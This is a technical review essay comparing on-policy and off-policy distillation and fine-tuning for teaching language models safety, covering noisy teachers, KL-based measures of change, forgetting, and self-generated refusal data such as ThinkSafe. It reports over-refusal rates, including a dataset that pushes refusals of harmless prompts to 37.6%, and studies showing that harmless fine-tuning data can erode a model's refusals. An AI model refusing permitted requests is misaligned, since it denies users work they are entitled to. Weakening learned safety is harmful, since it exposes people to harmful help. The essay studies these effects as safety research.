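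The method works only if the teacher's probabilities rank the student's options correctly. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a teacher that aims at the point (−2, 2) on a plane, with some random scatter, and earns a reward whenever it lands on or above the horizontal axis. A student confined to the vertical line through the origin matches the teacher most closely by aiming at (0, 2), and succeeds 97.7% of the time. A student confined to the diagonal, where both coordinates are equal, matches it most closely at (0, 0), and succeeds 50% of the time. Neither student can match the teacher exactly, but only the diagonal student has to change its vertical coordinate, which determines the reward.

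Real teachers show similar differences. Zhang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter student separately with two 7-billion-parameter teachers. On competition mathematics, the student rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, but only to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

### Teachers that make random mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, published in the same month, June 2026, keep realizability and drop the assumption that the teacher is worth copying exactly. They imagine a clean expert $\pi^*$ that the developers would like to match, and a teacher that is a noisy version of it:

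$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s).$$

At each token, the teacher follows the expert with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws from a noise distribution $\nu$. This describes a large model that occasionally makes mistakes, or a person who makes typing errors.

The probability that a demonstration of $T$ tokens has no corrupted token is $(1-\eta)^T$. In the worst case, one corrupted token changes the situation so much that the student can learn nothing from the rest of the demonstration about what the expert would do on a clean prefix. The student can then learn about a late token only from demonstrations that are clean up to that token, and these are very rare when responses are long. Sriraman and colleagues prove that learning from recorded responses can need more data by a factor of about $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, even if the learner knows the noise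 level and distribution.

When the student writes the prefix and the teacher only labels it, a teacher error corrupts one label without affecting the rest of the response. At a noise rate of $\eta = 5\%$, at least 19 in 20 labels still come from the expert, and training can average out the others. If the expert is deterministic and the noise never gives any one token a probability above $\rho$, noise multiplies the data needed by about $1/(1-\eta(1+\rho))^2$, regardless of response length. The table sets $\rho = 0.01$ and ignores constants.

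| Noise per token | Tokens | Chance of a clean demonstration | Data factor, teacher writes | Data factor, student writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 74% | 1.4 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 30 | 21% | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 500 | 0.66% | 155 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 500 | 7 in a trillion | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 |

For nondeterministic experts, the guarantee is weaker, and the amount of data grows with $T^2/(1-\eta)^2$. At 500 tokens and 5% noise, this is about 280,000, far below 1.5 × 10¹¹. At 1% noise it is about 255,000, well above the 155 in the table. So the general polynomial bound is an improvement only when responses are long and noisy enough.

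The exponential penalty is also a worst case. If a teacher misspells a word at token 40 but continues sensibly, the student can still learn something from token 41. The penalty is realistic for mistakes that derail what follows, such as a wrong intermediate result in a calculation.

Sriraman and colleagues tested such a case by training small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each step. In the noisy version, the teacher had a 20% chance of making a mistake at each token, and after its first mistake it wrote only random tokens. SFT learned fastest from a clean teacher but learned nothing from the noisy one. Standard on-policy distillation also learned nothing from the noisy teacher, even after more than a million interactions with it. Only the researchers' own variants, called NAIL, succeeded, reaching perfect accuracy.

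The main difference between NAIL and standard on-policy distillation is that NAIL's student always picks its most probable token instead of sampling one at random. Random sampling adds the student's own noise to the prefixes, which may make the teacher's feedback on them of little use. On GSM8K, Sriraman and colleagues made a teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature until it solved no problems, and only one NAIL variant made progress. These tests support querying the teacher on the student's prefixes, but they don't show that standard on-policy distillation works despite noise.

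### The dispute over teachers with the student's architecture

The two explanations conflict in a common setup, where developers train a model with reinforcement learning and then use it to teach another model of the same architecture. Sriraman and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that on-policy distillation beats SFT in this setup. They reason that realizability can't explain the advantage, because the student can represent such a teacher, but that noise might. Zhang and colleagues tested this setup on three tasks and found that on-policy distillation had no advantage over SFT.

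The conflict arises partly because the two groups judge the student by different standards. Zhang and colleagues compare it with its actual teacher, mistakes included, while Sriraman and colleagues compare it with how the teacher would perform without those mistakes. If a teacher scores 80% but would score 95% without its mistakes, a student that scores 80% meets the first standard but not the second.

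The experiments agree with the theory where the two overlap. In the addition task, the teacher and student were the same kind of small transformer, and SFT was the fastest method when the teacher was clean. On-policy methods clearly beat SFT in the GSM8K test at the normal temperature, but the student had 270 million parameters and the teacher had a billion, so realizability was in doubt. That teacher also solved only 60% of the problems, so noise could have contributed.

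Neither paper contains an experiment in which standard on-policy distillation beats SFT with a teacher that shares the student's architecture. Noise could still reasonably explain such results elsewhere, but Zhang and colleagues have the more direct evidence on this kind of teacher.

### What the teacher reveals

When a student can't represent its teacher exactly, its error can grow with response length, and on-policy data alone doesn't fix this. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, a bounded and symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the best available student is at distance $\varepsilon^2$ from the teacher, the log loss can select one at a distance of about $T\varepsilon^2$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$ and 500 tokens, that is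 0.05. The same problem affects every method that adds up a loss per token, including the objectives used in interactive imitation learning. An estimator that compares whole responses avoids the growth with length and needs only the teacher's recorded responses, but it is impractical to compute.

A student's distance from its teacher may be the wrong thing to minimize. Zhang and colleagues compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller student distilled from it. The share of responses containing the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, but accuracy differed by only 5.5 points. Differences in how models word refusals are just as harmless as differences in how often they use "wait".

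*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, October 2026) examines how the information a teacher provides affects whether the student should learn from its own responses or the teacher's. It studies reverse KL, the usual choice in on-policy distillation, which penalizes the student for writing what the teacher would not write. If the teacher provides its probability for every possible next token, both kinds of responses are equally useful, and the best methods for each reach the same optimal rate. If it provides only the probability of the token that appears in the text, learning from the student's responses can take far more data than learning from the teacher's. Suppose the student writes "Sure" and the teacher gives it a probability of 2%. This shows that "Sure" is a poor choice, but not which of the thousands of other tokens would be better. A token written by the teacher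 would have provided an example of a better choice.

Liu and colleagues also show that common on-policy objectives can choose the wrong student. For example, student A might often open with "Sure" and continue badly, while student B almost never opens that way but would continue even worse if it did. B looks worse on responses that A wrote, though it would be much safer in use. Their remedy gives less weight to prefixes that the candidate student would seldom write. Their guarantees don't depend explicitly on response length, but they do depend on a bound on how far the student and teacher diverge, and this bound can grow with length.

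These results change what to expect from a larger teacher. In the honesty example, training on all of the teacher's probabilities would expose the student to the 1% option before the student had sampled it. In longer responses, though, the rest of the rare answer would still follow prefixes that the teacher seldom writes. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, used full probabilities to distill 8-billion-parameter teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. They separately varied the source of the responses, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate.

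Piskorz and colleagues found that on-policy data was no better on the training task, even with a teacher eight times the student's size. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's responses and 73% with the teacher's. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL, which trains the student to cover everything the teacher might write, gave 71–73% throughout, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. On harder versions of Countdown, however, training on the student's own responses gave better results with both directions, although the advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

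Combining several teachers brings another risk. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that forward KL leads the student to the ordinary average of its teachers' probabilities, and reverse KL to a rescaled geometric average. Suppose a safety teacher refuses a request 99% of the time and a second teacher refuses it 50% of the time. The student would refuse about 75% of the time under forward KL and 91% under reverse KL, so reverse KL keeps more of the confident teacher's preference. But if the safety teacher refuses 90% of the time and the second teacher only 0.01%, the student would refuse 45% of the time under forward KL and 3% under reverse KL, because under reverse KL a teacher that is very sure of the wrong answer can nearly cancel the other. Di and colleagues point out that the starting model can act as a second teacher when training keeps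 the student close to it.

### Human, larger and self-instructed safety teachers

A human annotator is strictly unrealizable, because no model reproduces a person exactly. This hardly matters for a plain refusal, which a model can easily learn to write, but it does matter when the annotator uses knowledge the model lacks, such as recognizing that a list of household chemicals is dangerous. Feedback on the model's own responses would not supply that knowledge either. In that case the model is like the student on the diagonal, whose limits affect the reward itself.

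Annotators also make mistakes, but many of these come from misjudging the whole request, which leads them to write a fluent, helpful, harmful answer from beginning to end. If this happens for 2% of requests, 98% of the demonstrations are sound whatever their length, and the exponential factor doesn't apply. Noise in single tokens has little effect on short refusals, as the 30-token rows of the table show. It would matter more in long written explanations or records of multi-step tasks, where one slip can change everything after it.

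When the teacher is a larger model, a small student can probably represent the decision whether to refuse an obvious request, but it may be unable to follow a long argument about a borderline one. Copying that argument could teach the student the style of the reasoning without the judgement behind it. On-policy feedback can help most in these borderline cases, provided that the teacher's probabilities distinguish the student's safe responses from its unsafe ones. Training on the teacher's own responses may provide some of the same benefit if the student is also given the teacher's full probabilities.

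The third kind of teacher is the same model with a safety instruction added. It has the student's architecture and starts from the student's parameters, so it is close to realizable, though exact realizability isn't guaranteed. The student has to behave without the instruction as the teacher does with it. Training can plausibly build the effect of a fixed instruction, such as "refuse dangerous requests", into the parameters. But the instruction Lee and colleagues used also includes the information that the request is harmful, which the student has to work out for itself. Where it can't, it can't reliably match the teacher. If all the training requests are harmful, the student could still match the teacher on them by refusing everything, so harmless requests are needed to show whether it can tell the two apart.

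If Zhang and colleagues' explanation is right, then for requests the student can judge, SFT on the instructed model's answers, sampled once before training, should teach safety about as well as fresh sampling with the same teacher. The Countdown results suggest that this should also hold for moderately different requests. Noise could change the prediction for reasoning models, because their long chains of thought give the teacher many chances to make mistakes. Filtering out unsafe answers would remove some of these mistakes, but not those that leave the final answer safe.

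We shouldn't rely too much on this prediction, because when Thinking Machines ran SFT on a model's own unaltered samples, the model got worse at following instructions even though the teacher was perfectly realizable. This result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a good copy only with enough data and successful optimization. A fair test of the prediction would therefore use plenty of samples, tune the learning rate for each method, and give both students the same kind of feedback at each token. It would also have to measure safety separately from other abilities.

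## Why training on its own outputs changes a model less

A model's own responses may make better training data even when errors don't compound, because learning from them changes less of what the model already does. The model sometimes gave such responses before training, so training only has to make them more common. Refusals written by another model may contain wording and reasoning that the model being trained almost never produces. If side effects grow with the size of the change, training a model on its own responses should do less damage to its other abilities and to any safety behavior it already has.

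### Measuring change in two directions

Researchers usually measure the change with KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the responses to a prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

This is the average log ratio over responses drawn from $p$, so responses that are rare under $p$ contribute little. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Forward KL puts the reference distribution first, and reverse KL puts it second. When a student learns from a teacher, the reference is the teacher. When researchers measure how far training has moved a model, the reference is the original model. In that second case, forward KL is large if the trained model has almost stopped giving responses that the original often gave, and reverse KL is large if the trained model often gives responses that the original almost never gave.

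### The closest safe target

Suppose a safety filter accepts some responses to a prompt and rejects the rest. Lee and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions containing only accepted responses, the closest to the original model in reverse KL is the model's own output distribution with the rejected responses removed. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove the same lemma for correct answers instead of safe ones.

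The proof is short. Let $p$ be the original model and $\alpha$ the probability that the filter accepts its response. Removing the rejected responses and rescaling the others gives $p^+(y)=p(y)/\alpha$ for every accepted $y$. Now take any distribution $r$ that contains only accepted responses. For these responses $p(y)=\alpha\,p^+(y)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=\sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{\alpha\,p^+(y)}=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+).$$

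The term $-\log\alpha$ is the same for every $r$. The other term is never negative, and it is zero only if $r=p^+$. So $p^+$ is the unique closest choice.

In the following example, a model usually complies with a harmful request but sometimes refuses in one of two styles. The teacher always refuses, mostly in the style that the model rarely uses.

| Response | Original model | Its own output, filtered | Teacher |
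|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses in style A | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Refuses in style B | 5% | 25% | 90% |
| Reverse KL from the original | 0 | 1.61 nats | 2.56 nats |

Filtering makes each refusal five times as likely, a change of $\log 5 = 1.61$ nats. Matching the teacher's distribution takes a change 0.95 nats larger but adds no safety, since both targets refuse every time. If a safety instruction led the model to always refuse, using each style half the time, as could happen with Lee and colleagues' method, the change would be 1.75 nats, slightly above the minimum.

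The advantage is smaller when measured by forward KL. Forward KL from the original model is infinite for any target that never complies, so suppose that both targets still comply 1% of the time. A formula in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) splits the distance into one part for the change in the success rate and another for changes in the mix of responses within the successful and unsuccessful groups. Cutting compliance from 80% to 1% adds 3.19 nats, whichever refusals replace it. The teacher's different mix of refusals adds only 0.24 nats, because the original model refused only 20% of the time. *Denser ≠ Better* applies the formula to on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher's mix can also differ from the student's. Sampling from the student therefore doesn't remove this second part of the distance.

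Lee and colleagues use the lemma to show that, for harmless requests, filtering can change the target's average score, on any scale from 0 to 1, by at most $1-\alpha$. If the filter passes 98% of a model's answers to mathematics problems, the accuracy of the filtered answers is within two percentage points of that of the unfiltered answers. A model trained on the filtered answers can still differ from the target.

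Reinforcement learning tends towards the same target. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each update in effect discards the model's failed outputs and moves the model towards its successful ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to the fully successful policy closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. The proof assumes a simpler family of models than neural networks, so it helps explain the tendency in neural networks but doesn't guarantee it.

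### Forgetting after SFT and reinforcement learning

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether smaller changes mean less forgetting by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For SFT, the mathematics and science answers came from stronger models (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o). Reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. Because settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, the researchers trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs. With reinforcement learning, scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed as the model learned the new task. When SFT reached similar scores on the new task, scores on those benchmarks fell much more. The benchmarks covered areas such as coding, common sense and truthfulness, but none contained harmful requests.

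Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause in an image-recognition network small enough to train to completion many times. The network learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. They measured forgetting by how well the network still classified pictures of clothing, which it had also learned to do. Forward KL from the original network, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL accounted for 93%, and measures of weight change for 34% to 58%. In the language models, forward KL accounted for 71%. The change in a network's outputs therefore predicted forgetting better than the change in its weights.

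They also computed the correct labels closest to the original network's own predictions and ran SFT on those. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. On-policy training is therefore one way to find a nearby target, but a fixed dataset can work at least as well if someone can find the right data.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen models. After training a model on one task, they measured its average drop in performance on five others, including the safety datasets WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. The SFT answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average drop on the others, in percentage points.

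| Model and training | Instruction following | General knowledge | Countdown arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | +25.2, lost 27.8 | +11.1, lost 38.5 | +25.5, lost 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | +18.4, lost 3.4 | +14.6, gained 0.2 | +60.4, gained 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | +24.2, lost 5.6 | +9.4, lost 14.6 | +10.4, lost 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement learning | +17.0, lost 0.2 | +8.4, lost 0.2 | +29.2, gained 0.3 |

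Because the losses are averages, they don't show how much of the damage was to safety.

Both groups tried to find out which feature of reinforcement learning protects old abilities. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty, which made little difference except for Llama models trained on instruction following. They also tried an older algorithm that doesn't compare each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Models trained with it learned less but still forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the protection comes from penalizing wrong answers, which SFT doesn't do. It doesn't seem to, because on-policy training that used only correct answers behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning, while an offline method that penalized wrong answers behaved like SFT. On-policy data is therefore the most likely cause in these experiments.

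### When a nearby target still causes forgetting

One of Chen and colleagues' comparisons shows a gap in the argument from the lemma. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them. This is the lemma's closest target, with correctness as the filter. Yet when Llama 3.2 1B learned general knowledge this way, it lost 34.6 points on the other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. It lost 0.3 with reinforcement learning. The forward KL from the starting model was 39.3 after SFT on a fixed set of its own answers and 4.1 after reinforcement learning.

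So a nearby target doesn't guarantee a small change. A likely reason is that fresh samples have a natural stopping point that fixed ones lack. If every response the model now writes is correct, training on its fresh samples makes no change on average, because

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Training on a fixed file of five answers keeps moving the model towards those particular answers, even after it has learned to answer correctly. This would also fit the Thinking Machines result, in which SFT on a model's own unfiltered samples made it worse at following instructions.

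The learning rate may matter more than the source of the responses. In their distillation experiments, Piskorz and colleagues measured forgetting on seven benchmarks outside the training task. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and the source of the responses made much less difference. Across a range of learning rates on Countdown, training on the teacher's responses caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy training in nearly every comparison. With forward KL, the lower rate avoided most of the forgetting and reduced accuracy on the new task only slightly.

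This seems to contradict the two earlier studies, but the experiments trained toward different targets. Piskorz and colleagues used the same teacher for both kinds of training, so the student was learning the same behavior whoever wrote the responses. In the other studies, SFT copied another model's answers, while reinforcement learning could settle on any successful answers close to the model's own. Those studies may therefore show the benefit of a nearby target more than the benefit of on-policy sampling. The difference in targets can't explain why fixed self-generated answers did so badly, but the learning rate could be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in that case too, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data.

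The link between KL and forgetting is also weaker outside Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, and a larger KL didn't always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, although each estimate came from only six training runs.

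### Learning another model's style

*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, reports experiments on what a model loses when it learns from another model. Student models trained on teacher models' answers to ordinary chat prompts mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning. Qwen students lost ability even when the teacher was a stronger model, such as Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

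The proposed explanation is that the student picks up a style of reasoning that it can't use well. Qwen models normally lay out their mathematical work with headings and formulas, but they stopped after training on a small Llama model's answers. A little training on chat answers that the student had written before learning from the teacher usually restored most of its mathematical performance, so the underlying ability must have survived.

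Two other results from the same experiments suggest that distance alone doesn't explain the loss. The student's perplexity on the teacher's text only weakly predicted the loss. And models trained on their own answers, written under an instruction to talk like a pirate, lost little or nothing, except on an instruction-following test that penalizes such talk. Pirate talk is very far from a model's normal output, but the model probably still reasons in its own way when it writes like that.

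Perplexity also has a flaw as a measure of distance, because it treats every unlikely token as equally foreign. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, correct for how uncertain the model was at each point. They score the token $x_t$ in the text as

$$\varphi_t=\log p_t(x_t)+H(p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token and $H(p_t)$ is its entropy, the average surprise the model would expect from its own choice. For text the model samples itself, the score averages zero. Suppose a token has a probability of 1%. If the model was choosing evenly among 100 tokens, the score is 0, because any choice would have been just as surprising. If the model gave 99% to one other token, the score is about −4.5, a sign that somebody else wrote the text.

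Using this score, Zhang and colleagues found that a few tokens account for most of the mismatch between a model and outside text. When a model failed to solve a problem itself, they had it rewrite the outside solution, taking guidance from that solution mainly at points that left little room for choice. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT on DeepSeek R1's original solutions lowered the average on competition mathematics from 33.5% to 30.1%, while SFT on a mix of the model's own correct solutions and the rewritten ones raised it to 36.6%. The difference in forgetting was smaller, with general reasoning falling from 61.8% to 59.9% after training on the original solutions and to 60.3% after training on the mix. Zhang and colleagues caution that these experiments, which used problems with objectively correct answers, don't show that their method can replace RLHF for teaching values.

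### Losing safety that a model already has

Later training can damage a model's abilities, including safety. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the loss on an old task in terms of how much the model has changed on that task's own prompts and prefixes. Staying close to the original model on new data therefore protects the old task only if the two kinds of data are similar. A model that changes little on mathematics problems could still change a great deal on requests for weapons.

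Harmless data can cause such a change. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. A content filter flagged none of the examples, yet the trained models became more willing to answer harmful requests. On a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), average scores for three models on three benchmarks ranged from 1.9 to 2.8, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 after training on ordinary harmless data.

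Wang and colleagues then kept the answers the same and varied how often the original model refused the requests. As this initial refusal rate rose from 6% to 88%, the harmfulness score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03. A higher refusal rate meant the model had to change more to fit the training examples. Because the answers were identical, their authorship can't explain the rise in the score.

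But the size of the change on the training data can't predict the damage by itself, because a large change didn't always carry over to other requests. If the training requests shared a superficial feature, the model could learn to answer requests with that feature and keep refusing others. In two conditions where the model had initially refused more than 90% of the training requests, attack success after training was 5% when the requests shared such a feature and 69% when they didn't.

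Generative replay is meant to prevent this kind of loss by mixing examples of the old behavior, written by the model itself, into the new training data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) asked models to write safety-related requests and then answer them. When a guard model flagged an answer as unsafe, the researchers replaced it with a revised one. These examples made up 10% of the data when the models later trained on mathematics, medicine and other tasks. The table gives the average share of harmful responses after that training.

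| Model | No safety data | AEGIS, an outside dataset | BeaverTails, an outside dataset | Generative replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

Accuracy on the new task usually fell by less than a percentage point, although Mistral lost about nine points on one task. For OLMo 2, the only model whose original safety data were public, replay did about as well as the original data (0.50% with replay and 0.60% with the original data).

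The outside datasets differ from the replayed examples in their requests and quality as well as their authorship, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-written answers. Replay also made the model safer than it had been before the new training. Llama 3 initially gave harmful responses to 10.5% of WildJailbreak prompts, which rose to about 23% after training on mathematics alone but fell below 1% with replay. Unaltered copies of the old behavior would hardly explain this improvement, but the revised answers could, since they covered requests that the original model had handled badly. Fang and colleagues found that revising the unsafe answers improved safety more than leaving them out.

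*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows theoretically why the training data has to include examples of the old behavior. It treats a model as a mixture of old and new behavior. If SFT uses only new examples, the old behavior's share eventually falls to zero, and if 10% of the examples show the old behavior, its share settles at 10%. A real model can do better than this when the prompts make clear which behavior fits, for example when one is a request for a proof and another is a request for a poison.

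### Why a small change may not be enough

The case for small changes is weakest when the starting model is unsafe. The lemma's minimum change, $-\log\alpha$, is only 0.01 nats if the model already refuses 99% of the time, but it is 6.9 nats if the model refuses one time in a thousand. In the second case, developers would also have to draw about 1,000 responses to find one refusal. Limiting how far the model can move would then preserve the harmful behavior. In the example with two styles of refusal, a limit of 0.5 nats of reverse KL would leave the model complying about 34% of the time, even if training reduced compliance as much as the limit allowed.

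Errors in the filter matter more with an unsafe model too. Suppose the filter misses one harmful response in twenty. The model in the example complies 80% of the time, so 4% of all its responses are harmful ones that get through, alongside the 20% that are safe. One accepted response in six is then harmful. For a teacher that complies only 1% of the time, the figure would be about one in 2,000. (A model's own data can also carry hidden traits that no filter would notice in the text.)

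A small change also doesn't show that new safety behavior will spread to new situations, because the lemma compares responses to one prompt at a time. Suppose one model learns to refuse harmful requests in general, and another learns to refuse only requests that resemble the training set. Both could match the filtered target perfectly on every training prompt. They would then have changed equally by any KL measured on those prompts, and the difference between them would appear only on new prompts.

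Some evidence from mathematics suggests that gains from on-policy training carry over more to other areas. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies on-policy fine-tuning as the main reason that some models trained on mathematics also do well in other areas, whether they learned by reinforcement learning or SFT. But one model can outscore another in those areas simply because it forgot less, so the advantage may partly come from keeping abilities the model already had.

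Other results suggest that data can be too close to the model to teach it much. When Zhang and colleagues ignored only the most foreign tokens during SFT, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.0% on mathematics. It averaged 52.7% when they also ignored moderately foreign tokens, about the same as when they kept nearly everything. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, willingness to answer spread furthest when training required a large change and the model had no shortcut. If refusals spread the same way, a model would learn most about safety from examples that it had been getting wrong and that required it to change its behavior substantially.

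## Refusals written by another model compared with the model's own

To find out whether a model learns more from its own refusals, researchers have to change only who wrote them. Few experiments do this completely. The experiments below use responses generated before training began, so they compare outside data with fixed self-generated data and don't measure any benefit of sampling during training.

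### The safety tax

People can easily write a short refusal, but a reasoning model also needs an example of the thinking that precedes it. Developers usually take this from a larger model, or write one passage and reuse it. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tried both on the reasoning model s1.1-32B, with 1,000 examples of each kind. Their own dataset, DirectRefusal, puts a fixed, short piece of thinking before every refusal. The other examples came from *SafeChain* (2025), a dataset meant to make reasoning models safer while preserving their reasoning. A DeepSeek-R1 model wrote its long chains of thought. (Huang and colleagues give that model's size as 70 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues as 685 billion.)

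| s1.1-32B | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues coined the term safety tax for this loss, and *SAVeR²* (2026) measures it as the drop in a model's reasoning score.

Huang and colleagues suspected that training on data resembling the model's own writing would harm its reasoning less. Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score on a set of graduate-level science questions by only 1 point, compared with 7 for s1.1-32B. DeepSeek32B is related to the model that wrote SafeChain's responses. But its harmful answers also fell by only 9 points, compared with 30 for s1.1-32B. DeepSeek32B may have kept its reasoning ability partly because it learned little from the training, but that can't fully explain the result, because a third model,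 LIMO32B, lost 8 points on the same questions and became no safer.

### How ThinkSafe builds its data

In ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues train a model on its own refusals of harmful requests and its own responses to harmless ones. They take the requests from SafeChain, but not its answers. Before training, the model writes one response to each request, including its thinking. For harmful requests only, they add a line that tells the model to refuse. The safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 then filters the responses to both kinds of request, and the model trains on the remaining ones without the added line.

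The method assumes that a model that complies with a harmful request may still be able to recognize the harm when prompted. This seems true of Qwen3-8B. It gives harmful responses to 35% of HarmBench requests, but with the added line, only 0.16% of its responses to SafeChain's harmful requests failed the filter. For the weaker R1-Distill-1.5B, 12.9% failed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work on a model that has never had safety training.

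The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. STAR-1 contains 1,000 examples, selected by a judge model, in which a larger teacher model reasons from written safety policies. The combined rate is the average of four rates: the harmful-response rates on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Training data | Harmful responses, average | Over-refusal | Combined rate | Reasoning accuracy |
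|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 0.4% | 19.6% | 76.1% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.1% | 37.6% | 23.0% | 78.0% |
| SafeChain | 38.9% | 1.2% | 29.4% | 78.7% |
| STAR-1 | 18.3% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 78.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6% | 1.2% | 4.5% | 78.4% |

ThinkSafe was clearly the safest, while SafeChain made the model more harmful than it had been. The model reasoned slightly better after training on any of the datasets, including the teachers', so there was no safety tax at this size. At other sizes, SafeChain lowered reasoning accuracy by 5.1 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 3.5 points for Qwen3-14B, while ThinkSafe lowered it by 1.0 and 0.4 points.

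### How much of the gain comes from the instruction

ThinkSafe's refusals and SafeChain's answers were written by different models, and only the model writing ThinkSafe's refusals had been told to refuse. To test the effect of this instruction, Lee and colleagues removed it and followed SafeChain's filtering protocol, which keeps a request only if five sampled answers are all safe. The combined rate for Qwen3-8B was then 21.3%, slightly worse than with no training.

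Much of this failure comes from the filter, which is more likely to pass requests that the model already answers safely. A request that the model answers safely 95% of the time is about 25 times as likely to pass as one it answers safely half the time.

ThinkSafe leads SafeChain by about 25 points. Replacing the teacher's answers with the model's own under the same protocol accounts for about 8 of those points (from 29.4% to 21.3%). The instruction, together with a filter that requires only one safe answer, accounts for the other 17 or so. This split is approximate, partly because the teacher and the student would pass the five-answer test on different requests.

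Instructing the model to refuse also fails for some requests. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) used a similar recipe to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion. After one attempt with a refusal instruction, 19.9% of the requests had no usable refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%. Without the retries, the training set would have lost thousands of requests that were probably among the hardest.

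### Exchanging refusals between models

In a better test of authorship, the instruction stays the same and only the model that follows it changes. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, which are similar in size but come from different families, each write a ThinkSafe dataset. They then trained each model on the other's dataset.

Training on each other's data made both models reason worse. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on R1-Distill's data, but only half a point after training on its own. Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-7B also reasoned worse after the same exchange.

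Training on Qwen's refusals improved safety more than training on the model's own. R1-Distill-1.5B's combined rate fell by 14.3 points with Qwen's refusals and by 8.0 points with its own. In the repeat, R1-Distill-7B improved by 25.3 with Qwen's refusals (apparently also in points) and by 14.3 points with its own. The Qwen models were safer to begin with, so their refusals may have been better examples, and that seems to have mattered more than familiar wording.

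Lee and colleagues also tried larger teachers from the student's own family, again with the refusal instruction. They compared results by dividing the gain in reasoning by the gain in safety. For R1-Distill-1.5B, self-generated data gave a higher ratio than data from the 8-billion-parameter teacher. This doesn't show which student was better, because a larger gain in safety lowers the ratio. R1-Distill-1.5B trained on its own data gained 3.5 points in reasoning and 8.0 in safety, a ratio of 0.44. A student that gained more on both, with 4 points in reasoning and 12 in safety, would have a ratio of only 0.33.

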